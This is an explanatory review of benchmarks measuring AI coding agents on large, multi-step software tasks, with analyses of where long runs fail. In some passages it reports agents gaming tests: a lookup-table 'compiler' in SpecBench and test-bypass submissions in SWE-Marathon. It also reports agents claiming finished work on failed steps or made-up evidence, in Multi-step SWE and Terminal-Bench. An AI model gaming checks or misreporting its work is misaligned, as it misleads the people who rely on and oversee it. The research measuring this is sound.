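To explain the failures, Peng and colleagues used fixed rules to search the record of each attempt for signs of trouble, such as a needed file that the agent never opened or a repair that it never tested. A language model that was not told the outcome judged whether the agent had understood the request and made a workable plan. They counted each failed task as one unit and divided it among all the problems they found in it. Of the average agent's 93 or so failed tasks with a usable record, trouble locating the right code accounted for 30.9 units, or a third, and faulty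 or missing edits for 25.3. In almost all of the locating trouble (30.0 units), the agent reached some of the affected files and modules but missed others. Agents hardly ever worked in the wrong place altogether.

That label applies to any failed attempt that edited some, but not all, of the files the original developers edited. With 65 files to match, most failed attempts would get the label even if something else caused the failure. Some agents may also have had a good reason not to edit a file.

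Counting files gives better evidence, although it also compares the agents' work with the developers' solution. Peng and colleagues left out files that the developers had created, since the agents could not have found those. Each agent opened between 46% and 86% of the files that the developers had changed, and edited between 37% and 65% of them. For individual functions, the edited share was 21% to 53%. Of the files the agents changed, 65% to 80% were ones the developers had also changed. So the agents edited in roughly the right area but left a large part of the work undone.

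An agent can open a file that needs to change but leave it alone because it doesn't see why. When the shop adds a country to its login token, an agent might open the phone app's code, find nothing about countries and move on, even though the app can't read the new token format.

More time would probably not have helped much. The best agent used an average of 58 minutes of the six hours available, which suggests that it usually stopped because it treated the task as finished. One exception is GPT-5.6 Sol with the OpenCode scaffold, which submitted nothing on 49 tasks, mostly after running out of time.

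### What a list of the right files is worth

Peng and colleagues then gave three of the agents more help by adding a tree of the files involved and a specification of the interfaces to each proposal, both taken from the developers' solution.

| Agent | Solved with proposal only | Solved with files and interfaces | New-behaviour tests passed with proposal only | New-behaviour tests passed with files and interfaces |
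|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 14% | 34% | 52.7% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 3% | 25% | 28.6% | 56.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, OpenCode | 1% | 17% | 18.3% | 31.6% |

The extra information brought gains of 16 to 22 percentage points, and Opus 5 cost no more to run than before. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which had solved only one task before, did better with the information than Opus 5 had done without it. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in working out what to change and how the pieces should connect.

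Even so, Opus 5 failed two out of three tasks when it knew which files to change and what the interfaces should look like. Agents also did badly on the Python packages in *FeatureBench*, where they had the interfaces from the start. Writing several thousand lines that work together is hard even for an agent that already has the design.

The experiment can't separate the value of the file tree from that of the interface specification. The file tree shows the agent where to look, while the interface specification settles design decisions that programmers often get wrong when they work separately. In the shop, the file tree would list the gateway, the app and the login service, and the interface specification would define whether the Netherlands is written as NL or 31.

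Some of the gain may also come from facts that no agent could have worked out. Peng and colleagues note that a proposal may rely on clarifications in discussion threads that the agents never saw. A human developer would ask for this missing information. To the extent that the added specification supplied it, the 20 points reflect missing information rather than a weakness of the agents.

### Two repositories that have to agree

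*Lolbench* tasks are both large and tightly coupled. *CrossSWE* (Chen et al., November 2026) comes closer to testing coupling separately from size. Its 171 tasks come from the history of real projects, and each requires changes in at least two repositories, with 165 requiring exactly two.

Chen and colleagues ran the tests for the requested behaviour on every combination of changed and unchanged repositories. The login fault between oauth2-proxy and Higress needed four runs: neither repository changed, only oauth2-proxy changed, only Higress changed, and both changed. A task with five repositories needs 32 runs. They kept a task only if the tests passed with every repository changed and failed on all other combinations.

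This procedure proves that half of the developers' solution doesn't work on its own, but someone might still have solved the problem by changing only one repository. Higress, for example, might in principle have split the merged cookies itself. The procedure does rule out tasks in which the second repository needed only cleanup, and a human check had already removed those in which it needed only new documentation.

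The agent's working environment contains all the affected repositories and a description of how they should behave together. This removes part of the search that agents failed at in *Lolbench*, but the agent still has to find the right files. Using the mini-SWE-agent scaffold, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 58.5% of the tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 52.6%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 50.3%, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next 45.0% and GLM-5.3 Flash 43.9%. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 33 steps and $0.35 per task, far below the limits of 300 steps and $10.

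Chen and colleagues then split the 165 two-repository tasks into 330 tasks in which the agent had to change only one repository, though both were still present. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 64.6% of these, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 61.8%.

GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash both scored far higher on joint changes than they would have if success on one side were independent of success on the other. With independent success, GPT-6.1 Sol would have scored about 42% (0.646 × 0.646), but it scored 58.5%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would have scored 38%, but it scored 52.6%. When GPT-6.1 Sol can do one side of a task, it seems to manage the other about nine times in ten (58.5 ÷ 64.6). That is plausible, because a single misunderstanding of the request ruins both sides.

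The one-sided score also limits how much difficulty the need for agreement can add. If it added none, an agent would solve a joint task whenever it could have solved each side separately. That can't happen more often than it solves a side on average, which is 64.6% of the time. The measured rate for joint tasks is six points lower, so the need for the two sides to agree can have reduced it by at most six points.

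The two rates come from slightly different task sets, because the one-sided tasks leave out the six tasks with three or more repositories, but this makes little difference. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 100 of the 171 joint tasks. Its rate on the other 165 would be 60.6% if it failed all six of the larger tasks and 57.0% if it solved them all. The need for agreement can therefore have lowered its rate by at most four to eight points, depending on how it did on those six. Chance could also account for some of that gap, although DeepSeek has a nine-point gap in the same direction.

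These results count against the claim that interaction is the main obstacle, at least when there are only two components and the agent already knows that both are involved. An agent that fails the joint task would usually have failed at least one of its two parts even if given that part alone.

But the one-sided tasks also involve interaction. The requested behaviour fails unless both repositories have their changes, so the repository that the agent leaves alone presumably already contains the developers' half. The agent can read that half first, but it still has to write code that fits it. Some of the 35% of one-sided attempts that failed may well have failed because the new code did not fit. The comparison therefore measures only the added difficulty of choosing the interface and writing both halves of it, which is less than the full difficulty of interaction.

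This may explain why Chen and colleagues' analysis of failed attempts seems to suggest the opposite. They assigned one primary cause to each failure they classified, and the most common cause for every model was a mismatch between repositories, such as incompatible interfaces or a broken build. Mismatches accounted for 44.2% of GPT-6.1 Sol's failures, 41.2% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's and 29.2% of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's. GPT-6.1 Sol failed 71 tasks, and no whole number of them rounds to 44.2%, so Chen and colleagues probably classified only some. If the share holds for all 71, mismatches were the primary cause of failure in about 31 tasks, or 18% of the benchmark.

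That is more than twice the largest loss consistent with the one-sided comparison. Both figures can be right if the model also often misread the interface in the one-sided tasks, or if many of the mismatched solutions had another fault that would have made them fail anyway. Either way, fixing every mismatch would not raise the score by 18 points.

Chen and colleagues also compare GPT-6.1 Sol's result with its 75.2% on DeepSWE, and they take the difference as a sign that work across repositories is harder. But the two sets differ in more than the number of repositories. DeepSWE has 113 long programming tasks that its makers wrote from scratch, according to the research group Epoch AI, while the *CrossSWE* tasks come from real development histories. The one-sided *CrossSWE* tasks, which require changes to only one repository, are a better baseline. GPT-6.1 Sol scores 11 points lower on them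 than on DeepSWE and loses another six points when it has to change both repositories, so having to change a second repository accounts for less than half of the gap.

### From two components to dozens

A small drop in success at the second component can still lead to a large drop over many components. If GPT-6.1 Sol's figures held over a longer series, it would get the first component right 64.6% of the time and each later one about nine times in ten, provided that everything before it was right. It would then complete ten components about 27% of the time, compared with about 1% if failures were independent. Nobody has measured this, since only six of the *CrossSWE* tasks involve more than two repositories, and the chance of getting the next component right may not stay constant. But the calculation shows how an agent could do fairly well on two repositories and badly on 65 files, even if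 making them agree is not especially difficult.

Success falls steeply as tasks grow. *SWE-Nexus* (2026) sorts programming tasks into three tiers by scope. With the Claude Code scaffold, the average success rate across 12 models fell from 55.2% in the smallest tier to 20.4% in the middle one and 7.4% in the largest. Scores that give credit for partial work fell more slowly, from 69.3% to 50.0% to 28.1%, so agents still got part of the work right on larger tasks.

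Repeated attempts helped little. With four tries at each of the largest tasks, the average success rate rose from 7.4% to 10.2%. It would have reached about 26% if the tries had been independent and every task had the same chance of success, so each model tends to fail the same tasks repeatedly.

### Models that the tests left out

These scores cover only the models tested, and newer ones soon came out. Peng and colleagues tested Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Flash and MiniMax M3, but no model from Google. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) lists release dates of 1 September for Claude Fable 5.1 and 3 September for GPT-6 Astra, so both were available before the *Lolbench* results came out. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed before the end of the month, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October.

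Chen and colleagues' list is newer but leans towards cheaper models. Three of the five have "Flash" in their names, a label companies usually give to small, fast versions. They left out Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. The *FeatureBench* scoreboard of May 2026 predates all of these models.

There is little basis for guessing how the missing models would do. In the Rails tests, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 each succeeded in 58 of 63 attempts, at a total cost of $75 for Fable 5.1 and $120 for Opus 5. But since both scored 92%, the tests can hardly show whether one of them would find more of the 65 files. Opus 4.7's jump on *FeatureBench* suggests that 14% on *Lolbench* and 58.5% on *CrossSWE* may not be the limit for agents at the end of 2026.

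## How well do agents build and extend whole programs?

In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt the bioinformatics toolkit gotree without seeing the original code. Gotree has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. The rebuild took 14 hours and cost $251, while Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks for the same job. The best copies passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only an unusual case in a little-used command for date annotations.

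An agent can write thousands of lines of code whose parts work together, which is evidence against the idea that language models are inherently unable to integrate many parts. But gotree was a finished program, and the agent could run it any number of times to see the correct output. Agents do much worse when they have to keep extending a program while its requirements change.

### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

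In a MirrorCode task, the agent gets a program's documentation, some example tests, and a working copy that it can run with any input but can't open. It has no internet access and can't use other people's libraries. Without source code to translate piece by piece, it has to work out the whole program's structure itself.

The 25 target programs include Unix utilities (small command-line tools), interpreters (programs that run code written in some language) and compression tools. Epoch AI runs hundreds or thousands of tests on each copy and requires exactly the same output as the original. A task counts as solved only if every test passes, so even the gotree copy counts as a failure. The agent can run about two-thirds of the tests while it works. The rest stay hidden, so an agent can't pass by storing the expected answers in a table. Epoch AI scores each copy on a separate system without the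 original program, which prevents the copy from calling the original. The researchers also told agents to cheat, and none succeeded.

Epoch AI reports that many coding benchmarks limit spending to between $1 and $10 per attempt, even for work that would take a person weeks. An attempt at one of the largest MirrorCode programs cost $2,600 and ran for 19 days with no human involved.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced the full benchmark in late June. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that at launch, Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%. Epoch AI put the best models of a year earlier at about 30%. Every model reliably rebuilt small programs such as uuid, but none rebuilt any of the largest. Failed copies usually still passed at least 90% of the tests.

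It is unclear how much of the remaining gap larger budgets would close. In April, *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) presented the preliminary results as evidence that AI could already do some coding tasks that take people weeks. By then, according to Axis of Ordinary's summary in *Links for 2026-04-12* (2026), Opus 4.6 had rebuilt gotree, and agents working on harder programs were still making progress when they ran out of tokens. Epoch AI thought a larger budget could plausibly let Opus 4.6 rebuild Pkl, a programming language and the hardest task in the preliminary results. By June, an attempt could cost thousands of dollars, and still no model had rebuilt one of the largest programs.

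Epoch AI's running leaderboard is harder than the launch test. It uses only the 15 medium and large programs, each in two programming languages (generally Go and Ada), with three attempts at each of the 30 tasks. Each attempt is limited to 10 billion tokens and seven days, so the 19-day run would now exceed the limit. A model that scores 56% on the leaderboard has done considerably more than Opus 4.7 did at launch.

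The target programs are open source, so the models have probably seen their code in training and might recall it instead of working it out. Epoch AI screened for memorization. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of it and failed on programs that did, the opposite of what recall alone would produce. Epoch AI concludes that memorization may have contributed to the results but did not dominate them. When agents have to write in Ada, which has far less public code than Go, remembered lines are less useful, although a remembered design would still help.

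### The same model, with no tests to run

In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on 200 programs in May. Opus 4.7 solved none of the programs but passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of them, the best result among nine models. Within a week, GPT-5.5, which was not one of the nine, solved a first program. It wrote the program in C at one reasoning setting and in Python at the other (Lieret, 2026, *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh*).

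Differences between the programs explain part of the gap between 56% and zero. Those in *ProgramBench* include FFmpeg, which processes video, and the PHP interpreter. They have a median of 8,635 lines and 770 tests, and an attempt must pass every test to succeed.

The agents also worked under different conditions. In *ProgramBench* they could run the original program but never saw a test. Opus 4.7 spent $3.81 on an average attempt, about a sixty-fifth of what it spent on gotree. The limits of six hours and 1,000 steps rarely ended an attempt, since agents chose to submit their work in 98.1% of all attempts. An agent in MirrorCode can run the visible tests, see which ones still fail, and keep working. An agent in *ProgramBench* has to think of every check itself, and it stops when it can't think of another. The programs and scaffolds also differ, so the comparison can't show how much of the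 difference in results is due to the visible tests. But in *FeatureBench*, an agent solved three times as many tasks when Zhou and colleagues let it read the hidden tests.

Agents also organise their programs differently from people. Among the copies that passed at least 75% of the tests, the median had 1,173 lines of code in three files, compared with 3,068 lines in 15 files for the originals. GPT-5.4 typically wrote nearly all of its code in a single action. Putting a program in one long file doesn't lower its *ProgramBench* score, because it can still behave just like the original, but it may make new features much harder to add later.

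Features that work on their own can also fail when used together. In *SpecBench* (2026), agents build a system from a specification. Visible tests check each feature separately, and hidden tests combine features. For a database, the visible tests might select rows, join two tables and group results in separate queries, while a hidden test might do all three in one query. The 30 tasks range from a parser for a simple data format to an operating system kernel. Every leading agent scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, but the gap between visible and hidden scores grew by 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size, according to the paper's abstract.

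The researchers treat this gap as a measure of reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the intended work. They are clearly right in one case, where the agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up stored answers to the tests. Other agents may have built features that did not work together, which is an ordinary integration failure.

### Jobs of 40 to 400 hours

In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 20 jobs that they estimate would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. Eight involve reproducing or extending existing software, such as translating Kubernetes from Go into Rust so that it passes about 3,600 tests. Five involve cloning products such as Slack and Excel, and for four of these an AI agent also operates the finished product to judge how well it works for a user. The other seven involve machine learning or optimisation.

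In June, 13 pairs of model and scaffold, with models including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, attempted each job five times, and no pair reached a 30% success rate. The median attempt used 7.6 million tokens, but a few very large ones, up to 877 million, raised the average to 27.2 million. The models wrote about 0.5% of all tokens used. Most of the rest was the record of earlier work, which the scaffold sends to the model again at every call.

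Attempts that used more tokens did not succeed more often. When Desai and colleagues ranked the attempts at each job by token use, the fifth that used the most succeeded 8.3% of the time, and the fifth that used the fewest succeeded 11.3% of the time. Attempts that go badly tend to run longer, so this doesn't prove that a larger token budget is useless.

The agents did not know their time limits, which ranged from two to ten hours. A language model sorted 526 failures by cause and attributed 31% to timeouts and 42%, the largest group, to submitted code that did not work. Agents also submitted 132 attempts, about 10% of the total, that contained a way around the tests. The defences caught every one that the researchers identified.

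### Copying a program and extending one

Suppose an agent has to rewrite the online shop's login service in another programming language. It can send any request to the old service and make the new one respond the same way, even to a token with an empty signature field. It doesn't need to know that the warehouse scanners send such tokens. If its first guess is wrong, it will see the error the next time it compares the two services' responses.

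If the shop wants the country field added to the token, no running program can show the agent the correct result, because the new behaviour doesn't exist yet. The agent has to work from a written request, which it may misread, and decide which old behaviour to change and which to keep. The old service was a perfect reference for the rewrite, but its token format is now out of date, though nearly all its other behaviour is still correct.

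When people keep requesting changes to a program, the agent has to implement each one on top of the code it has already written. The program therefore needs a design that can accommodate requests nobody has made yet, whereas the design of a copy only has to suit one fixed set of behaviours.

Even one round of extension is difficult for agents. *RoadmapBench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests them on 115 version upgrades from 17 open-source projects. Agents receive the old version and a list of what the new one must do, usually with about five items. In the median upgrade, the original developers had changed about 3,700 lines in 51 files. In May, Opus 4.7 completed 39.1% of the upgrades within two hours each and earned an average of 69% of the credit available for individual items. Its solve rate fell from 48% on the upgrades that touched the fewest files to 19% on those that touched the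 most.

That is a good result compared with the 14% that the newer Opus 5 scored on *Lolbench*, where the median change is smaller. One likely reason is that the *RoadmapBench* lists give function names, inputs, default values and error behaviour, which the *Lolbench* proposals mostly don't specify. The *RoadmapBench* projects are also much smaller.

### Five to fifteen requests in a row

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, November 2026) tested how well agents extend a program over many rounds. Each of its 69 tasks is a chain of 5 to 15 steps on one program, with 574 steps in all. A step is a whole job that a developer might hand over, such as moving an interpreter for the Lua language from version 5.3 to 5.4, and the agent has two to four hours to do it. The agent starts each later step with the files it left at the end of the previous one, even if its work was wrong.

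The tasks come in four families:

- In optimisation tasks, the agent makes one group of functions after another faster, without changing their output.
- In migration tasks, it moves an old application to newer versions of the software underneath, and the application must keep behaving as it did.
- In feature tasks, it adds what successive releases of a real project added.
- In version-upgrade tasks, it builds a system to the first version of a standard and then carries it through later versions, changing old behaviour where the standard changed.

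A mostly hidden set of tests grades each step, and for most steps it also checks behaviour from earlier ones. The agent passes a step only if every test passes. In optimisation tasks, its code must also be faster than the reference solution. An agent that fails a step still goes on to the next and can fix its earlier mistakes, but it solves the task only if it passes every step. The results below are from four attempts by each model at each task.

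| Model | Attempts that solved the whole task | Tasks solved at least once in four attempts | Steps passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18.5% | 31.9% | 56.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.8% | 24.6% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 10.1% | 27.5% | 40.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.1% | 21.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.9% | 15.9% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 6.5% | 15.9% | 35.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4.0% | 8.7% | 24.4% |
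| MiMo 2.6 Pro | 2.9% | 5.8% | 22.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 13.9% |

Thirty-eight of the 69 tasks were not solved by any model. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 are too close to rank, since the margin of error on each score is about seven or eight points either way. Both used a different scaffold from the Google and OpenAI models.

Repeated attempts helped some models much more than others. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, Gemini 4 Argon would have solved 35% of the tasks at least once and Fable 5.1 would have solved 54%. Gemini 4 Argon actually solved 27.5%, and Fable 5.1 solved only 24.6% because it tended to succeed on the same tasks each time.

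### What 18.5% means for a single step

Tasks have 8.3 steps on average. If the steps were independent and equally hard, Opus 5.5's 18.5% success rate on whole tasks would imply a success rate of about 82% per step (0.185^(1/8.3)).

The agent passed only 56.8% of its steps. If steps passed independently at that rate, it would have solved about 0.9% of the tasks (0.568^8.3), a twentieth of the share it actually solved. Its passes must therefore have been concentrated in some of its attempts.

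The step results for all nine models confirm this. Agents passed 70.2% of steps that followed a pass, but only 14.1% of steps that followed a failure. A failed step may leave broken code that causes the next one to fail, but a mix of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern. Differences between the models explain little of the gap. If each model passed steps at random at its own average rate, the figures would be about 40% and 33%. The rest must come from differences between tasks, broken code carried forward, or both. Starting each step from a correct solution to the earlier ones would separate these explanations, and Zeng and colleagues list that experiment as future work.

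Many attempts also fail early. In the first fifth of a task, 54.7% of Opus 5.5's attempts had passed every step so far, compared with 19.2% in the last fifth. About a third of the attempts that passed the early steps therefore passed all the later ones too, which implies a pass rate of roughly 85% per step after the start. In tasks that begin with an empty folder, the first step is often by far the largest because it requires a complete working system. The reference solution to the first step of the PHP task has about 37,000 lines.

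In the Ethereum task, an average pass rate across steps would hide a large drop in the later steps. Ethereum is a cryptocurrency network whose rules have changed in a series of upgrades. The agent writes a tool that calculates what transactions do under the original rules, then updates it for 13 later versions in turn. Nine models made four attempts each, for a total of 36. Of these, 13 to 16 passed each of the first seven steps, 10 to 12 passed each of the next four, and only 3 to 6 passed each of the last three, which add new cryptographic functions among other changes.

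If the 14 steps were independent, an attempt would have about a one in 30 million chance of passing them all, given their pass rates. Three of the 36 attempts did, two by Opus 5.5 and one by GPT-6.1 Sol. Those three were also the only attempts to pass the thirteenth step, the hardest, so the success rate for the whole task was the same as for that step. Six attempts passed the final step, including three that had failed the thirteenth.

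### Which kind of extension is hardest

The four families differ in length, which distorts a direct comparison of their scores. The last column of this table roughly corrects for this by giving the per-step success rate that would produce Opus 5.5's score if the steps were equal and independent.

| Family | Tasks | Average steps per task | Solved, all models | Solved, Opus 5.5 | Equivalent rate per step, Opus 5.5 |
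|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | 18 | 6.3 | 15.0% | 34.7% | 84% |
| Migration | 13 | 8.5 | 13.9% | 19.2% | 82% |
| Feature | 18 | 10.8 | 5.1% | 12.5% | 82% |
| Version upgrade | 20 | 7.8 | 2.9% | 8.8% | 73% |

In optimisation and migration tasks, the agent can compare its program with an original that already behaves correctly, much as it can in MirrorCode. Agents produced correct output in 94.3% of the optimisation steps, and most of their failures there came from correct code that ran too slowly. In the other two task families, the agent works mainly from a description of behaviour that its program doesn't have yet, and the models solved far fewer tasks.

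Some of that difference comes from the length of the chains. Opus 5.5 did as well per step on features as on migrations, but it solved fewer feature tasks because their chains are longer. Version upgrades stay well behind even after correcting for length, and they most often require an agent to revise what it built earlier. Lua 5.3, for example, introduced a separate type for whole numbers, which changed the results of some calculations that had been correct under Lua 5.2. Of the 20 version-upgrade tasks, 16 were not solved by any model.

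The low score on the version-upgrade tasks may partly reflect how hard it is to build a PHP interpreter or a database server from scratch, as well as changing requirements. These tasks all start from an empty or skeleton folder, while every optimisation and migration task starts from code that people wrote. Agents on migration tasks also had internet access.

SlopCodeBench, a smaller test in which agents extend their own Python programs over 196 checkpoints, more directly measures how much scores fall when old behaviour must keep working. On the scoreboard of the data company Snorkel AI, GPT-6 Astra passed 16% of the checkpoints under the strict score, which reruns all the earlier tests, and 32% under the "iso" score, which takes each checkpoint in isolation. So about half of the checkpoints it passed in isolation failed the strict score because something older no longer worked.

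### Work that agents reported as finished

Agents in *Multi-step SWE* rarely failed because they ran out of time. Only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the limit, although agents could see how much time they had left. For six of the nine models, the median failed step used between 24% and 37% of its time, leaving well over an hour. Passing and failing attempts at the same step by the same model took about equally long. These runs can't show whether a longer limit would help, because agents usually stopped well before the existing one.

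Zeng and colleagues had a language model classify the final reports from 2,157 steps, without telling it which steps had passed. In 52% of the failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no problem. In another 26%, it named a failing check or a missing feature but stopped anyway, typically with about an hour left. It cited the time limit in only 3% and wrote no final report in the remaining 19%.

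Some models' reports of success are more reliable than others'. Of the steps that Opus 5.5 reported as complete with no known problem, 26% had failed, compared with 43% of all its steps. For Grok 4.7 the figures were 82% and 86%, so its reports of success carried almost no information.

The agents usually stopped once the public tests and their own tests passed. In a task to build a layout engine for web pages, Fable 5.1 passed every public test but got the size of floating elements wrong. The public tests included two cases of that kind, and the hidden tests included 22. Attempts that passed steps where others failed mostly differed in having something independent to check against. In a task to build the software that encrypts web connections, Opus 5.5 found an established conformance test suite among the packages on its machine, ran it, fixed the faults it exposed, and passed. Gemini 4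 Argon tested its version against a single existing program and failed.

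## Where do long runs go wrong, and what reduces the failures?

In one test, GPT-5 had to build a small website inside a repository and save it with git, which records a project's changes. In its second step, the agent ran a command to move into the repository. The command failed without printing an error, so the agent assumed it had worked and wrote every page in the wrong folder. The first sign of trouble came at step 23, when the agent tried to save the pages and git reported that there was no repository there.

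In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the point where each of 1,184 failed runs, including this one, went wrong. The runs came from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks whose tests check only the final state of the computer. Seven models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, attempted 89 tasks with three scaffolds and passed between 19% and 45%, depending on the pairing of model and scaffold. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for each run, then two people read the full record and decided the final labels.

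The annotators marked the error that decided the outcome (median step 7), the point after which the agent never got back on course (about step 12), and the first visible sign of trouble (about step 16). The median failed run lasted 27 steps. Agents usually had less time to recover than the gap between the first two medians suggests. The median run left one step for recovery after the decisive error, and 39% of runs left none. But the annotators placed the point of no return according to what the agent went on to do, so a better agent might still have recovered later.

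Only 18% of the agents stopped soon after that point. Another 24% noticed that something was wrong but repaired the wrong thing, typically for 21 more steps. These runs account for 39% of all wasted steps. Others repeated an approach that had already failed or ran checks that could no longer change the result. In 26% of the failed runs, the agent claimed success on made-up evidence, usually after the run was already lost.

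In 71% of successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error. Signs of trouble appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs, but agents acted on at least one sign before the point of no return in 92% of the successful runs and 37% of the failed ones. Part of that gap comes from how the annotators defined the point of no return. A failed run often reaches that point before any sign appears, so the agent has nothing to act on.

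### First mistakes in 2,518 runs

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied a larger and more varied collection of runs: 1,851 on command-line tasks, 565 on software bugs and 102 on biological data analysis. The longest had 200 steps. Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, meaning the earliest decision that was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time and that led away from a solution. Two language models then sorted the mistakes into types.

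In 46% of the runs that went wrong, the first mistake was in reasoning or planning. Mistakes in carrying out actions, such as invalid commands, were more common overall, but only 35% of them were new, and the rest followed from earlier mistakes. After a first mistake, agents failed the task in 69.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never acknowledged the mistake. Rahman and colleagues call their recovery figures directional because they come from smaller samples.

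In about 43% of the failed runs, the failure built up through several weak decisions, with no single turning point. Zhao and colleagues' method assigns a decisive error to every failed run, so it probably makes some gradual failures look more sudden than they were.

Agents also often complete only part of longer office tasks. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab, has 108 desktop tasks that involve email, banking sites, spreadsheets and specialist software, and take a person a median of 1.6 hours. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks but earned 54.8% of the available partial credit, and cost about $72 per task. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each completed between 20% and 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none of those that take longer than 163 minutes.

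The researchers read the runs and concluded that the agents could click and write code well enough but lost track of the requirements and the state of the task. In one task, an agent was processing purchase requests when a chat message overrode one of the rules, and a later message changed the budget and the permitted suppliers. The agent did not properly revise the plan it had already built on the old rules.

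### Information that agents have but don't use

Zhao and colleagues attribute 57.9% of decisive errors to information that was available but that the agent ignored, forgot or misread. The largest group, 30.7% of all errors, was unchecked assumptions. In another 14.9%, the agent neglected an explicit requirement of the task. Missing knowledge caused 24.0%, and poor execution of a reasonable strategy caused 8.8%.

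One agent had to create a shared folder and got the message "sudo: not found", which means a program for running commands as administrator isn't installed. The agent concluded that it lacked permission and carefully set up the folder in a different place from the one the task had asked for.

Agents that change large codebases do something similar when they open some of the affected files and miss others, as in *Lolbench*. In both cases, the agent could have found the evidence that would have corrected it with a command or two. But an agent that has misunderstood its situation doesn't know which file would show the mistake, so simply reading more may not help. For example, the agent building the website had no reason to check which folder it was in, because it believed it already knew.

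Sometimes an agent hasn't been given the information it needs. Some *OSWORLD 2.0* tasks include a simulated user, whom the agent is supposed to ask for missing documents. In an application for an exchange visitor, weaker agents submitted the form without the financial evidence.

### Long contexts

The scaffold resends the instructions and the record of earlier work at every step. Together they make up the model's context, which gets long. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that one Qwen coding model averages 8 million tokens and 154 turns per problem on a set of software tasks. If that total counts the record every time the scaffold resends it, the scaffold sends an average of about 52,000 tokens per turn, the length of a short book.

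Models use long contexts less well than short ones, even when the context contains everything they need. *Slipstream* (2026) cites reported accuracy losses of 13.9% to 85%. *CORVUS* (2026) points to earlier findings that models often underuse information in the middle of a long prompt, and argues that duplicate or outdated text makes this worse. In a study reviewed in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, web agents completed 40–50% of short tasks but fewer than 10% when the same tasks came inside a longer history. Most failures came from agents losing sight of the goal and getting stuck in loops, and few from failing to find a fact.

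Long contexts can't explain most of the Terminal-Bench failures, however, because half of the decisive errors came by step 7, when the record was still short. They better explain the failures in *OSWORLD 2.0*, where Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task. In one task, an agent had to fill in an expense claim from receipts, bank records and an earlier report. It collected much of the evidence correctly, but the exact amounts and attachments were no longer right when it submitted the claim. *OSWORLD 2.0* attributes this to agents keeping such details only in their own condensed reasoning.

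### Mistakes that later work inherits

In Rahman and colleagues' software runs, 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps that followed a wrong one. For command-line tasks, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. New mistakes, as opposed to consequences of earlier ones, fell from 58% of all mistakes in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third.

An agent that errs on 3% of steps would get through a 28-step run, the average length for software, without a mistake about 43% of the time. In the other runs, mistakes come in clusters. As in *Multi-step SWE*, the clustering may occur partly because some tasks are too hard for the agent.

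Still, inheritance does happen, because the annotators saw it in individual runs. Each page that GPT-5 wrote for its website may have been good, but they all depended on a false assumption about the folder.

### Checks that share the agent's assumptions

When nothing in the environment had visibly broken, agents detected their first mistake in only about one run in seven. In 84.1% of the failed software and command-line runs, the final step looked correct on its own. In these runs, the agent had finished something and its own checks had passed. Agents in *Multi-step SWE* often reported failed steps as complete.

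Rahman and colleagues found that agents fixing software bugs overlooked their first mistake 76% of the time but still solved the task in 72% of the runs that contained a mistake. On command-line tasks, agents usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19%. The researchers think the environment made the difference, because a failing test shows what is wrong and a passing one confirms the repair. The two sets of tasks also differ in other ways and the samples are small, so the direction of the gap is more reliable than its size.

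Agents spend little effort finding and fixing their own errors. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, they devoted 9.8% of their activity to checking results and less than 7% to recovery and repair together. More checking would help only if it used information from outside the agent, because an agent's own tests repeat its assumptions, just as the shop programmers' sample tokens repeated theirs.

### Precise specifications and outside tests

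If agents fail because they guess, more detailed instructions should help. *The Specification Gap* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) tested this on 51 small programming tasks, each a single class with several functions that share data. Either one agent wrote the whole class, or two agents each wrote half the functions without communicating and a program joined the halves. The study then removed detail from the task descriptions in stages. With full descriptions, the single agent's code passed 88.6% of the tests and the pair's passed 58.2%. With only the functions' names and inputs, the single agent's code passed 55.8% and the pair's passed 24.6%.

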